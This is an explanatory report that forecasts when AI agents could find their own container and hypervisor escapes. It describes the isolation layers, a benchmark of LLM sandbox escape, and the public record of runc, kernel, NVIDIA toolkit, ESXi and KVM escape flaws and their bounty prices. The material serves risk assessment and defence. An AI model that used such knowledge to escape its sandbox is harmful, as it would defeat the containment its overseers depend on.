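# Forecasting when AI systems can find their own container and hypervisor escapes

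## How containers and virtual machines isolate code, and what an escape is

Containers and virtual machines are two ways of running a program on a computer without giving it access to the whole computer. Cloud companies use them to run many customers' programs on one server. Developers of AI agents, which are AI models that write and run code on their own, use them to isolate the code an agent runs from everything else. The computer that a container or virtual machine runs on is called the host. An escape happens when a failure in the boundary lets code inside gain access to the host or to another customer's workload. Human researchers have found such failures for many years. How soon AI systems will find new ones unaided depends on the boundary and on what counts as an escape.

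Most of these boundaries exist to protect the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and the network. A program cannot access these directly, so it makes system calls, which are requests to the kernel to do things like open a file or send data. Linux has about 350 kinds of system call. The code that handles each one runs with full control of the machine, so a mistake in that code can give the calling program the same control. These calls are part of the attack surface, which gVisor's *Security Model* defines as every interaction a malicious application can have with the rest of the system.

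### The isolation layers, from weakest to strongest

An ordinary container has the largest attack surface. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) describes a package that holds only a program and the libraries it needs, while the host's kernel supplies everything else. The kernel also isolates the container. Its namespaces hide other programs' files and processes, its control groups limit memory and processor time, and a filter named seccomp blocks chosen system calls. This filter usually blocks few calls. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) reports that Docker, the most widely used container system, blocks only 44 by default. Tightening the filter breaks software, and *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of 224 system calls for a typical installation of Ubuntu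 Linux. Programs in a container can therefore still reach most of the host kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that one kernel flaw is enough for an escape. The container runtime, the privileged program that sets a container up, adds some attack surface. One of the Leaky Vessels flaws of 2024 was in runc, the most common runtime.

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the container and the host kernel. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program on the host and reimplements Linux in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. It handles the isolated program's system calls, some of them without involving the host kernel. For example, when the program requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in an internal table. Other requests need the host kernel, but the Sentry can make only a short list of system calls to it, and a separate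 process manages the container's files. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, an attacker who wants to escape must exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code.

A general-purpose virtual machine isolates a program further by giving it emulated hardware with a complete guest kernel running on top. A program that takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To escape, it must get through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Code in the guest reaches the hypervisor only at a "VM exit", when the processor stops running the guest and passes control to the hypervisor. Many exits happen because the guest has used a device, and much of the virtualization code is for emulating devices. QEMU, the program that commonly supplies these devices for KVM (the hypervisor built into Linux), had more than 1.4 million lines of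 code and over 40 emulated devices when Agache and colleagues described it, and KVM added another 120,000 lines. VMware ESXi and Microsoft's Hyper-V install directly on the hardware instead of on top of a full operating system. Chandramouli (2018), in *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms*, calls hypervisors like these Type 1 and those that run on top of a full operating system Type 2. A Type 1 hypervisor still needs device code, which runs either in its own kernel or in a dedicated virtual machine.

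Amazon built Firecracker to get rid of most of that code. It keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with about 50,000 lines of Rust, another language that guards against memory errors. The resulting microVM has network and disk devices, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, but no USB, video or sound. It gives the guest only raw disk blocks, not shared folders, because filesystems are large and complex. A wrapper called the jailer confines Firecracker itself, so a guest that took over the Firecracker process would still be inside another sandbox. A microVM boots in under an eighth of a second and uses less than 5 megabytes of extra memory, which largely explains why Firecracker has spread. *SideKernel* (2026) lists Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services among Firecracker's users, along with E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two hosted sandboxes for AI agents.

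Separate hardware provides the strongest isolation but is the least economical option. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a history of containers and virtual machines, notes that both give a guest more access to the host's privileged software than a physically separate machine does. A program on its own machine shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor with anyone else, so an attacker is left with the network and any management systems the operator has attached. But each program then needs its own machine, whereas Agache and colleagues calculate that a shared server with a terabyte of memory can hold up to 8,000 of Lambda's smallest functions.

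### Why less reachable code usually means fewer flaws

Kernel flaws are concentrated in rarely used code. *Lock-in-Pop* (Li, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues, 2017) recorded which lines of the Linux kernel ran during everyday use of popular software, then checked where 40 severe kernel bugs had been. The everyday lines made up 12.4% of the kernel but contained only one of the bugs, when an even spread would have put about five there. Code that everybody runs is constantly tested, so mistakes are more likely to survive in code that few people run. A filter that blocks rarely used code should therefore reduce risk by more than the share of the code it blocks.

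The stronger layers permit far fewer host calls than Docker does. Anjali and colleagues counted 53 for gVisor in its default setup and 36 for Firecracker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, counted 84 and 55 in newer versions. The numbers seem to have grown, though the two teams counted slightly differently.

When Anjali and colleagues ran the same test workloads on each platform, plain Linux executed about 63,000 lines of host kernel code, Firecracker 77,000, and ordinary containers and gVisor about 91,000 each. Moving work out of the host kernel did not reduce the amount of host code that ran below the plain Linux level. But the workloads were benign, so the experiment measured the code that normal programs use, not the code a hostile program could reach. Agache and colleagues add that the host code a virtual machine monitor uses overlaps heavily with commonly used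 code paths. The finding therefore weakens arguments based simply on lines of code, but does little to weaken the case for a narrow interface.

The ranking is a rule of thumb. gVisor's developers argue that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than their design, because emulating a device can take more complicated code than answering a system call. They have an interest in saying so, but the technical point is sound. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn against reading too much into measurements of attack surface, because code that an attacker can reach may not be exploitable, and a product may have no published flaws only because nobody has studied it.

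### What does not count as an escape

Many incidents that the press would call breakouts involve no failure of the boundary. Some are misconfigurations, in which an operator starts a container with administrative rights over the host, or shares the host's own folders with it, and the isolation software works as configured. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as an escape if it reads a protected file on the host, whether through a bad setting or a software flaw. That is reasonable for testing whether real deployments are secure. Forecasts need to separate the two, because an operator can fix a setting in an afternoon, and exploiting one is no evidence that an AI system can find new flaws. The paper does sort the weaknesses in its 18 tasks by layer: four concern orchestration (the software that manages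 fleets of containers), eight the runtime and its settings, and six the kernel.

Other incidents happen over the network. A program with internet access can attack other companies' systems or send out data it holds, even from inside an intact microVM. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, writes that isolation without control of outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences." The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes the same distinction in its sandboxing protocol, which treats the tools a model may use, its isolation from the host and its network access as three independent settings. An attacker can also compromise the host over the network, without breaking the container, if the host runs a vulnerable service that the container can contact. These incidents may harm the victim as much as an escape would, but they don't show how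 hard the hypervisor is to break.

Hardware side channels are a harder case. Programs on one processor share its caches and other internal parts, and one program can sometimes infer another's data from how those parts behave. CyBOK's *Operating Systems Virtualisation Security*, a chapter of a reference work on computer security, credits the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder with the general principle behind this, that any mechanism two security domains share may leak information. Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine reliably stops such leaks. Side channels are marginal to the forecasting question because they give an attacker information but not control of the host, and because Marchand and colleagues leave them out of their benchmark.

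### Discovery, exploitation and chaining

An attacker facing a patched and correctly configured system has up to three tasks. Discovery means finding a mistake in the reachable code. Exploitation means building a program that reliably uses the mistake to take control, even on machines that differ slightly. Many mistakes can't be exploited because they only crash something or corrupt memory that is of no use to the attacker. Li and colleagues concede that their method overstates how many bugs an attacker could reliably use, because it treats a bug as dangerous once a program can run the faulty line. Chaining means combining exploits when one boundary sits behind another, as the host kernel sits behind the Sentry, or the jailer behind Firecracker.

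People who pay for security flaws pay different amounts for container escapes and virtual machine escapes. In August 2026 the cloud company Vercel (2026) opened a two-week contest with rewards of up to $50,000 per report for breaking its sandbox, which runs each customer's container inside a Firecracker microVM. Escapes from the container into the guest kernel earned nothing, because Vercel treats the microVM as its security boundary and the container as a convenience. Researchers also had to show the boundary breaking on a live system, so findings that came only from reading code did not qualify.

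The security margin of an isolation layer is the total bill, in skilled time and money:

*security margin = cost of discovery + cost of exploitation + cost of chaining*

An attacker will take the route that requires the least work, so the margin is the lowest such total over all the flaws within reach, and one easy flaw can make a layer weak even if all its others are hard. Because the total is a sum, speeding up one step can save no more than the time that step took. Suppose discovery takes an expert eight weeks and exploitation four, with no chaining. A tool that makes discovery ten times faster cuts the total from twelve weeks to just under five. Most of the remaining time is exploitation, so further progress in finding flaws makes little difference until exploitation also gets faster.

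A bounty is only a rough guide to the margin. Vercel's top prize is what one company chose to offer for a serious break, and the attack itself could cost much more or much less.

### Five events to forecast

"When can AI escape?" bundles together at least five events, each harder than the one before.

1. An AI system uses a misconfiguration. The margin here is zero, since the boundary is already open. Marchand and colleagues put most such cases in their two easiest grades, which they estimate would take a security professional less than 30 minutes.
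2. An AI system exploits a known vulnerability on a machine that lacks the fix. Somebody else has already paid for discovery, and often a published description narrows the remaining work. What is left is exploitation, which may still involve several careful steps.
3. An AI system finds and exploits a zero-day, a flaw the maintainers do not know about, in a general-purpose system. That could be an ordinary container on an up-to-date Linux kernel, or a virtual machine under QEMU with KVM, ESXi or Hyper-V. The attacker now pays for discovery as well, and prompt patching gives no protection because there is no patch.
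4. An AI system does the same against a fully patched microVM. There is far less code to search. In Firecracker's case the part that replaces QEMU is in Rust, which guards against memory errors, though KVM remains underneath, and an escape may need a second exploit to get past the jailer.
5. An AI system does that cheaply and reliably. This one is about price. If an attempt costs $1,000 and works one time in fifty, each success costs $50,000, which a government would pay without blinking and a petty criminal would not.

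Each event has a separate date for each layer it applies to. Zero-day escapes from ordinary containers could become cheap before anyone manages a single one from a microVM, so the events follow the listed order only within a layer. Some dates also depend on the defender, because the same AI system using the same known vulnerability will escape from a machine that is a month behind on updates and fail on one that is up to date. Budget matters too, since a lab that can afford thousands of attempts will succeed well before an attacker who can afford ten. Whoever succeeds first may not disclose it, so a public demonstration shows only that the event had happened by then.

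## Container escapes on public record

Human researchers published container escapes for about ten years before AI systems began to find them. The table below lists the best-known flaws. Severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale from 0 to 10 on which 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical.

| Flaw and disclosure date | Layer | Age at disclosure | Finders | Severity | Report to fix | Evidence of attacks |
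|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195), October 2016 | Shared kernel | 9 years | Phil Oester | 7.0–7.8 | Days | Yes, before the fix |
| CVE-2019-5736, February 2019 | Runtime (runc) | About 3.5 years | Adam Iwaniuk, Borys Popławski | 7.2 | At least 32 days | None in the advisory |
| Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), March 2022 | Shared kernel | 19 months | Max Kellermann | 7.8 | 3 days | Yes, after the fix |
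| Leaky Vessels (CVE-2024-21626), January 2024 | Runtime (runc) | 3 years | Rory McNamara | 8.6 | 51 days | None in a limited check |
| Leaky Vessels (CVE-2024-23651, -23652 and -23653), January 2024 | Image-building tool (BuildKit) | Unknown | Rory McNamara | Up to 10 | 51 days | None in a limited check |
| CVE-2024-0132, September 2024 | Runtime add-on (NVIDIA Container Toolkit) | Unknown | Wiz | 9.0 | 25 days | None in the advisory |
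| CVE-2025-23266, July 2025 | Runtime add-on (NVIDIA Container Toolkit) | Unknown | Nir Ohfeld, Shir Tamari | 9.0 | At most 46 days | None in the advisory |
| CVE-2025-31133, -52565 and -52881, November 2025 | Runtime (runc) | 8 to 10 years | Lei Wang, Li Fubang, Tõnis Tiigi | 7.3 each | At least 20 days | None in the advisory |

### Flaws in runtimes and their add-ons

Docker, Kubernetes and most other container systems start their containers with runc, so a flaw in it affects much of the industry. Sarai (2019) announced the first famous runc flaw in *CVE-2019-5736*, on behalf of runc's maintainers. It affected every version since Docker released runc in 2015. Sarai found a similar flaw in LXC, another container system, and people from the Apache Mesos project said their software was vulnerable too. Fowler (2019) opened Red Hat's record of the flaw, *CVE-2019-5736 runc*, on 10 January, 32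 days before the public fix. Red Hat patched its main product on the day of the fix but took another two weeks to patch some others.

Rory McNamara, a researcher at the security company Snyk, found all four Leaky Vessels flaws. One was in runc and three were in BuildKit, the tool Docker uses to build container images (the packages that containers start from). *Leaky Vessels* (Smith, 2024) gives an unusually full timeline. McNamara first noticed the flaws in the week of 20 November 2023, spent the following weeks verifying them and building working demonstrations, and reported all four on 11 December. One expert, with a team's support, therefore needed at most three weeks to prove four suspected flaws. This is one of the few public clues to how long exploitation takes. The timeline can't be used to estimate how long discovery takes, because it leaves out the searching McNamara did before the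 first find.

The runc flaw, one of the four Leaky Vessels vulnerabilities, dates to a test release from early 2021, according to the vulnerability database Vulners. OSV's *GHSA-xr7r-f8xq-vfvv* (2024) gives it a severity score of 8.6, and Nisimi (2024), in *‘Leaky Vessels’ Docker Vulnerabilities Found in Many Cloud Environments*, scores the four from 8.6 to 10. Nisimi also reports the runc flaw in 60% of cloud environments and the BuildKit flaws in 28%.

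Sarai (2025) states in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that two of the three flaws disclosed in November 2025 affected every known version of runc, and that the third affected every version since a 2017 test release. A fully patched copy of runc therefore contained at least one undiscovered escape for ten years. The difficulty of finding it kept attackers out. Sarai calls the mistakes "very easy-to-make logic flaws" and reports similar ones in two other runtimes, crun and youki. Li Fubang and Tõnis Tiigi independently found one of the three, which security researchers call a bug collision. This suggests that by 2025 several experts could have found the flaw.

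NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors, so many of the servers that run AI models have it. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported CVE-2024-0132 to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024 and estimated that the flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) lists its severity score as 9.0. Two Wiz researchers later won $30,000 for a second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. The contest's organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 5 June 2025 and published its advisory, *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), on 21 July. The prize is a rough market price for a working container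 escape, with the same weakness as Vercel's bounty.

Many of these flaws are less useful to an AI agent than their scores imply. Sarai notes that the 2025 runc flaws endanger only operators who run container images from sources they don't trust, and Wiz describes a similar condition for CVE-2024-0132. An agent that can build and start its own containers may be able to use such a flaw, but one confined to a single container that somebody else built and started usually can't, and would have to look for a way to escape through the kernel.

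### Kernel flaws and real attacks

Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe are flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary program take control of the whole machine. Researchers soon showed that both also worked from inside a container, because containers share the host's kernel. The developer Phil Oester discovered Dirty COW because an attacker had used it on one of his servers. Max Kellermann found Dirty Pipe while tracking down corrupted log files. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists both as flaws that attackers have used.

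A third kernel flaw, CVE-2022-0492, is less well known, but there is stronger evidence of its use in container attacks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warns in *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* that attackers are exploiting it on unpatched systems and that it allows an escape to the host. CISA added the flaw to its list only in June 2026, four years after its disclosure (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds Android and Linux Kernel flaws*).

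There is no comparable evidence for the runtime flaws. Smith writes that Snyk found no sign of attacks using Leaky Vessels, but Snyk had checked only some popular public images and did not call the search exhaustive. One plausible reason for the difference is that a kernel flaw is useful on any Linux machine, with or without containers, so more attackers build exploits for it. Another is that criminals can often find a container with careless settings and escape it without an exploit. The long delay over CVE-2022-0492 suggests that evidence of attacks on the newer flaws could still appear, so the blanks in the table are weak evidence that no attacks occurred.

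### How the flaws spread across the layers

Most weaknesses in container software are not escapes. *A Container Security Survey* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 200 container-related vulnerabilities. Its taxonomy has 47 categories across 11 attack vectors, according to *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (2025). On average, a category contains only four or five vulnerabilities, so a defence that eliminated one category would leave nearly all the others. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) describes an earlier collection of 223 container-related exploits. Collections this large include problems such as vulnerable programs inside an image, which can harm the container's owner without giving anyone access to the host.

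Escapes are fewer, and they also spread across several layers. Of the flaws in the table, five are in runc, three in BuildKit, two in NVIDIA's toolkit and two in the kernel. NanoVMs, a company that sells an alternative to containers, counted 16 container escapes between the start of 2025 and early February 2026. Eight were in runtimes, and the others were in software such as orchestrators that exposed a runtime to attack. In both counts, roughly half of the escapes are in runtimes. The table understates the kernel's share because it includes only the two most famous kernel flaws, and many others also work from inside a container.

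The privileged helper programs around a container are therefore a large part of the problem, even though the kernel has far more code. Wiz concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and recommends using at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization. If the runtime and its add-ons ran inside a virtual machine with the container, an attacker who exploited any flaw in the table would gain control of only the guest.

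### How often a serious escape appeared

A base rate for the years before AI discovery has to stop at the end of 2025, because AI systems found escape flaws of their own in 2026, such as the kernel flaw Copy Fail. The narrowest useful count covers high-severity escapes in runc alone. From the start of 2019 there were four disclosures: the three in the table and CVE-2021-30465, which Etienne Champetier reported in 2021. That makes one every 21 months. If disclosures arrive at random and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is

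*1 − e^(−4/7) ≈ 44%*

Four escapes in seven years are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The standard 95% interval runs from one escape every eight months to one every six years.

What to count matters even more than the statistical uncertainty:

| What counts as one escape | Number | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each disclosure of high-severity runc escapes | 4 | 2019–2025 | 21 months |
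| Each high-severity runc escape with its own CVE | 6 | 2019–2025 | 14 months |
| The same, plus the escapes in BuildKit and NVIDIA's toolkit | 12 | 2019–2025 | 7 months |
| Each runtime escape in NanoVMs' count | 8 | About 13 months | 7 weeks |
| Each escape of any kind in NanoVMs' count | 16 | About 13 months | Under 4 weeks |

The first and last rows differ more than twentyfold. NanoVMs has a commercial reason to count generously, but its wider definition is reasonable if an attacker will use any means of escape. The starting date also matters. Counting runc disclosures from runc's release in 2015 would give an average gap of more than two and a half years.

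The threshold for "serious" has a similar effect. runc's maintainers published four advisories between May 2022 and January 2024 and rated only one of them high. A cutoff of 8 would exclude the flaws of 2019 and 2025, which the maintainers scored at 7.2 and 7.3. Yet Red Hat's advisory for the same 2025 flaws has a score of 8.2, according to OSV's *RHSA-2025:19927* (2025). Sarai explains that the maintainers score a flaw in the context of runc alone, and that it would probably score much higher in a networked system like Kubernetes.

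Ten of the twelve flaws in the table's third row date from 2024 and 2025, partly because of which components the row covers. It leaves out, for example, a serious 2022 escape (CVE-2022-0811) in CRI-O, another program for running containers. Still, disclosures seem to have become more frequent while the advisories were crediting human researchers. A large number of disclosures in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that AI systems were finding the flaws, unless the advisories credit them by name.

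For an agent in an ordinary Docker container, the runc rows are the best starting point, though the true rate is higher because kernel flaws add to it. If the container has a graphics processor, the agent can also attack NVIDIA's toolkit. All of these rates depend on how many people were looking for flaws, so they don't measure how hard the flaws are to find. A tool that searches more code at lower cost could raise the rates even if the software stayed the same.

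### Gaps in the record

Public disclosures give only a minimum count of the escapes people have found. Someone was exploiting Dirty COW before the Linux maintainers knew about it, and it became public only because Oester was recording traffic to his server. Governments and criminals who find an escape have good reason to keep it secret, so outsiders can't know how many such flaws exist.

Researchers also study some software much more than other software. Wiz's team was investigating whether customers who share a graphics processor could see each other's data when it noticed how much of NVIDIA's toolkit an attacker could reach. It dropped the original project and turned to the toolkit, where it found a flaw that affected every version up to that point.

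Projects also differ in what they count as a vulnerability. Sarai writes that LXC appears to have bugs similar to the runc flaws of 2025, but its developers consider containers without a certain protective setting insecure by design, so they don't treat such escapes as security issues. Similar bugs can therefore appear as three CVEs in runc's history and be absent from LXC's. While fixing the 2025 flaws, runc's maintainers also fixed some suspicious code that they judged impossible to exploit, and the three CVEs don't include those fixes.

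Incomplete fixes instead raise the count, because one mistake can produce several entries. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) attributes CVE-2025-52881 to an incomplete fix for a flaw from 2019. Sarai writes that the maintainers knew this kind of attack was possible, had discussed it at conferences as future work, and were building a fuller defence when the report arrived. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Wiz found a way around NVIDIA's fix for CVE-2024-0132 within about five months, which led to a new entry, CVE-2025-23359, with the same score of 9.0. Dirty COW has a similar history. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, attempted a fix in 2005, but developers later removed it.

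These repeat entries exaggerate the number of separate mistakes, but each one was a real vulnerability in software that users believed they had patched. Old advisories also make new flaws easier to find because they show researchers which code has been vulnerable before. Li Fubang, for example, found a second way to attack CVE-2025-31133 by starting from Lei Wang's first report. AI systems can read the same advisories, so their early finds are likely to include variants of published flaws.

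After the 2025 disclosures, runc's maintainers audited the rest of the program for one of the three kinds of mistake and found no other dangerous cases. Seven months later, Sarai (2026) announced *CVE-2026-41579*, another runc flaw that could affect files on the host. It was low severity, and the maintainers published it without warning vendors in advance, partly because crun's developers had already fixed a similar issue in public.

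## Virtual machine escapes on public record

Researchers were publishing virtual machine escapes before containers became common. In 2009 Kostya Kortchinsky of the security company Immunity demonstrated Cloudburst, an escape from VMware's hypervisors. In 2015 Jason Geffner of CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a flaw in QEMU. The first escapes at the Pwn2Own hacking contest came in 2017, from VMware's desktop product, Workstation. Nobody exploited ESXi, VMware's product for data centres, at the contest until Nguyen Hoang Thach of STARLabs did so in May 2025 (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*).

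For flaws shown at Pwn2Own, the table gives the month of the demonstration and counts the time to a fix from that day.

| Flaw and date | Component | Age | Finder | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudburst (CVE-2009-1244), April 2009 | VMware: emulated graphics card | Unknown | Kostya Kortchinsky | Fix ready at disclosure |
| VENOM (CVE-2015-3456), May 2015 | QEMU: emulated floppy disk controller | 11 years | Jason Geffner | Fix ready at disclosure |
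| CVE-2025-22224, -22225 and -22226, March 2025 | ESXi: guest-host channel, kernel, shared folders | Probably 12 years or more | Microsoft | About 13 months after attackers probably had an exploit |
| CVE-2025-41236, May 2025 | ESXi: virtual network adapter | Unknown | Nguyen Hoang Thach | 60 days |
| CVE-2025-41237, May 2025 | ESXi: guest-host channel | Unknown | Corentin Bayet | 59 days |
| CVE-2025-41238, May 2025 | VMware Workstation: virtual storage adapter | Unknown | Thomas Bouzerar, Etienne Helluy-Lafont | 59 days |
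| CVE-2026-47876, May 2026 | ESXi: virtual network adapter | Unknown | Nguyen Hoang Thach | 74 days |
| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316), June 2026 | KVM on Arm processors | 2 years | Hyunwoo Kim | Unknown |
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), July 2026 | KVM on Intel and AMD processors | 16 years | Hyunwoo Kim | Fix merged 17 days before disclosure |

The ages of most VMware flaws are unknown because outsiders can't read the history of its code, but the fix times are better documented. VMware patched the flaws from the 2025 contest on 15 July (VMware, 2025) and those from the 2026 contest on 29 July (VMware, 2026). Both dates fall within the 90 days that the organisers allow before they publish details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026). But if a vendor needs two months to fix a flaw even after receiving a working exploit, its customers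 are exposed for that time to anyone else who has found the same flaw.

From the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026, at least four separate ESXi escapes became public. Attackers had used one, and three came from Pwn2Own. That is one every four or five months, compared with one every 21 months for high-severity runc disclosures. Pwn2Own offers a large prize for ESXi every year, and its schedule largely determines when such flaws become public, so the higher rate does not show that ESXi is weaker than runc.

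### Where the flaws cluster

Of the eleven CVEs in the table, five are in emulated devices (two in the network adapter and one each in graphics, floppy disk and storage). Three are in features that connect a guest to its host, such as shared folders, and three are in a kernel. NHS Digital (2025) lists a fourth VMware flaw from the 2025 contest, in another guest-host communication feature, but it only leaks information. The other three VMware flaws from that contest each have a severity score of 9.3.

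VENOM fits the finding by Li and colleagues that bugs survive in rarely used code, since few people were using a virtual floppy disk in 2015. But Nguyen escaped two years in a row through VMXNET3, VMware's standard high-speed network adapter, which a great many ESXi guests use all day. Everyday use tests a device against ordinary traffic, but not against the unusual input an attacker sends. Removing unused devices therefore helps, but the devices that every guest needs can still contain serious flaws.

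Exposure can also depend on configuration. Broadcom, which owns VMware, notes that the 2025 flaw in the VMXNET3 virtual network adapter did not affect guests using other kinds of adapter.

Sponsors influence where researchers look. The Zero Day Initiative's rules for Pwn2Own 2026 excluded flaws in 3D graphics acceleration and some older adapters. Google's KVM contest, as first announced, favored kernel code because flaws in QEMU, which emulates devices, did not count, according to SecurityWeek. The table's split between devices and kernel code therefore partly reflects what sponsors would pay for.

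### The attacks on ESXi

The three VMware flaws of March 2025 are the clearest evidence that attackers use virtual machine escapes outside contests. CyberMaxx's *3 Vulnerabilities Identified in VMware's ESXi Allowing for VM Escape* gives their severity scores as 9.3, 8.2 and 7.1, and says VMware had confirmed attacks when it released the patches.

The security company Huntress later analysed a toolkit that uses them. Timestamps in the files suggest that the exploit dates from February 2024 and its companion communication tool from November 2023 (SecurityWeek, 2026). Huntress attributes the toolkit to a well-resourced group, probably in a Chinese-speaking region. The toolkit works on 155 builds of ESXi, from version 5.1, which VMware released in 2012, to version 8.0. Supporting so many builds takes a lot of testing, so a group is unlikely to do it for a single break-in.

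If the dates are right, this group had a working ESXi escape for about 13 months before the vendor had a patch and 15 months before anyone exploited ESXi at Pwn2Own. The first private escape can therefore precede the first public one by more than a year.

This rare capability later spread to criminals, who did not have to discover anything themselves because many operators had not installed the patch. By February 2026, CISA was reporting that ransomware groups had begun to use CVE-2025-22225, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Warns VMware ESXi Vulnerability Is Being Exploited in Ransomware Campaigns* (2026). That was eleven months after the patch and about two years after the exploit's probable date. In January 2026, the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems, still counted more than 30,000 exposed instances.

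### Januscape and the age of KVM's flaws

The KVM hypervisor underlies much of the public cloud, so an escape from it affects more customers than an escape from almost any other hypervisor. Hyunwoo Kim demonstrated Januscape, a KVM escape, as a zero-day in kvmCTF, Google's reward programme for KVM. Google paid $250,000 for it, the programme's top reward, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). A customer renting one virtual machine could use the flaw to crash or take control of the physical server and every other guest on it. SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems* describes it as the first known KVM exploit that works on both Intel and AMD processors.

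The attacker needs administrative rights inside the guest, which cloud customers normally have but an AI agent may not. The host must also allow nested virtualization, which lets customers run virtual machines inside their own virtual machine. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) explains that customers are unaffected if their cloud provider doesn't allow nested virtualization, and that operators can switch it off while they wait for a patch.

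The Linux maintainers merged a fix on 19 June and the flaw became public on 6 July, but on 11 July updates were still pending for all seven Ubuntu releases that Arnold lists. Ubuntu's patch gap was therefore at least 22 days, and the flaw was public for the last five of them. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026), a notice to the university's administrators, reported no known attacks that July. Severity scores ranged from 7.8 to 9.3, depending on the scorer and the version of the scale.

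Januscape was Kim's second KVM escape in a few weeks. The first was ITScape, which Antipov (2026) reported in mid-June in *Арендовал виртуалку*. It had gone unnoticed for two years. The CyberSec Guru's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* calls ITScape the first public escape from KVM on 64-bit Arm processors. Before 2026, the best-known escape through KVM's own code, without using QEMU, was one that Felix Wilhelm of Google's Project Zero published in 2021.

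One person found two flaws in KVM in one summer, which suggests that KVM had few flaws on record partly because few people were able and willing to look for them. Google had been offering $250,000 for a full escape since June 2024. The Januscape flaw was almost 14 years old by then, but nobody used it to claim the money until two years later.

### Firecracker's shorter record

Far fewer vulnerabilities have been publicly reported in Firecracker's own code. Its best-known memory error is CVE-2019-18960, which its developers disclosed in December 2019. The flaw affected two releases and was in the device that carries messages between guest and host. It shows that Rust does not prevent every memory error, since code that handles a guest's memory directly has to bypass the language's protections.

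The table of general-purpose flaws gives a rough test of Firecracker's design. Three of the eleven flaws are in the graphics card, the floppy controller and shared folders, which Firecracker lacks. Another five are in network adapters, storage and guest-host channels, which Firecracker has in simpler versions written in Rust. One is in ESXi's own kernel. The last two are in KVM, which Firecracker depends on, so its small size does not protect against such flaws where a guest can reach them. By this count, the design removes about a quarter of the flaws and makes nearly half less likely.

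Bugs in the host's other kernel code matter too. *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) reports that a bug in the Linux kernel's networking code leaked host memory from Vercel's Firecracker-based service. Paulos Yibelo found the bug, also called PwnEscape, through Vercel's contest in 2026.

Firecracker has fewer published flaws partly because it is newer and fewer researchers have studied it. Amazon released it as open source in 2018, when VMware's products were already well over a decade old. A flaw that takes 11 or 16 years to surface in QEMU or KVM would not yet have surfaced in Firecracker.

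### What an escape is worth

Prices give a second measure of the security margin. A researcher who works for money will look for an escape only if the reward covers the time it takes and the risk of finding nothing. A high price that goes unclaimed is therefore some evidence that an escape is hard to find. These were the prizes at Pwn2Own in May 2026, with the number of entries that Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, lists in the schedule:

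| Target | Top prize for the exploit | Scheduled entries |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel (administrative rights on one machine) | $20,000 | 6 |
| KVM | $50,000 | 0 |
| Docker | $60,000 | 0 |
| containerd (another container runtime) | $60,000 | 0 |
| Firecracker | $100,000 | 0 |
| VMware ESXi | $150,000 | 2 |
| Microsoft Hyper-V | $250,000 | 0 |

Some of this ranking is plausible. A Linux kernel exploit, which often also works from inside a container, costs less than a seventh as much as an ESXi escape and attracted three times as many entries. The 2025 prizes listed in the Zero Day Initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category* also rose in a sensible order: $40,000 for Oracle's desktop hypervisor VirtualBox, $80,000 for VMware Workstation, $150,000 for ESXi and $250,000 for Hyper-V.

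Other parts of the ranking make no sense as a measure of difficulty. It implies that KVM is easier to escape than Docker, though an ordinary container is the weaker layer. The prize for escaping Firecracker is twice the prize for KVM, yet Firecracker runs on KVM, so one flaw could in principle win either prize. Childs (2026) writes in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* that Amazon's cloud division co-sponsored the contest, which allowed the organisers to increase the Firecracker reward.

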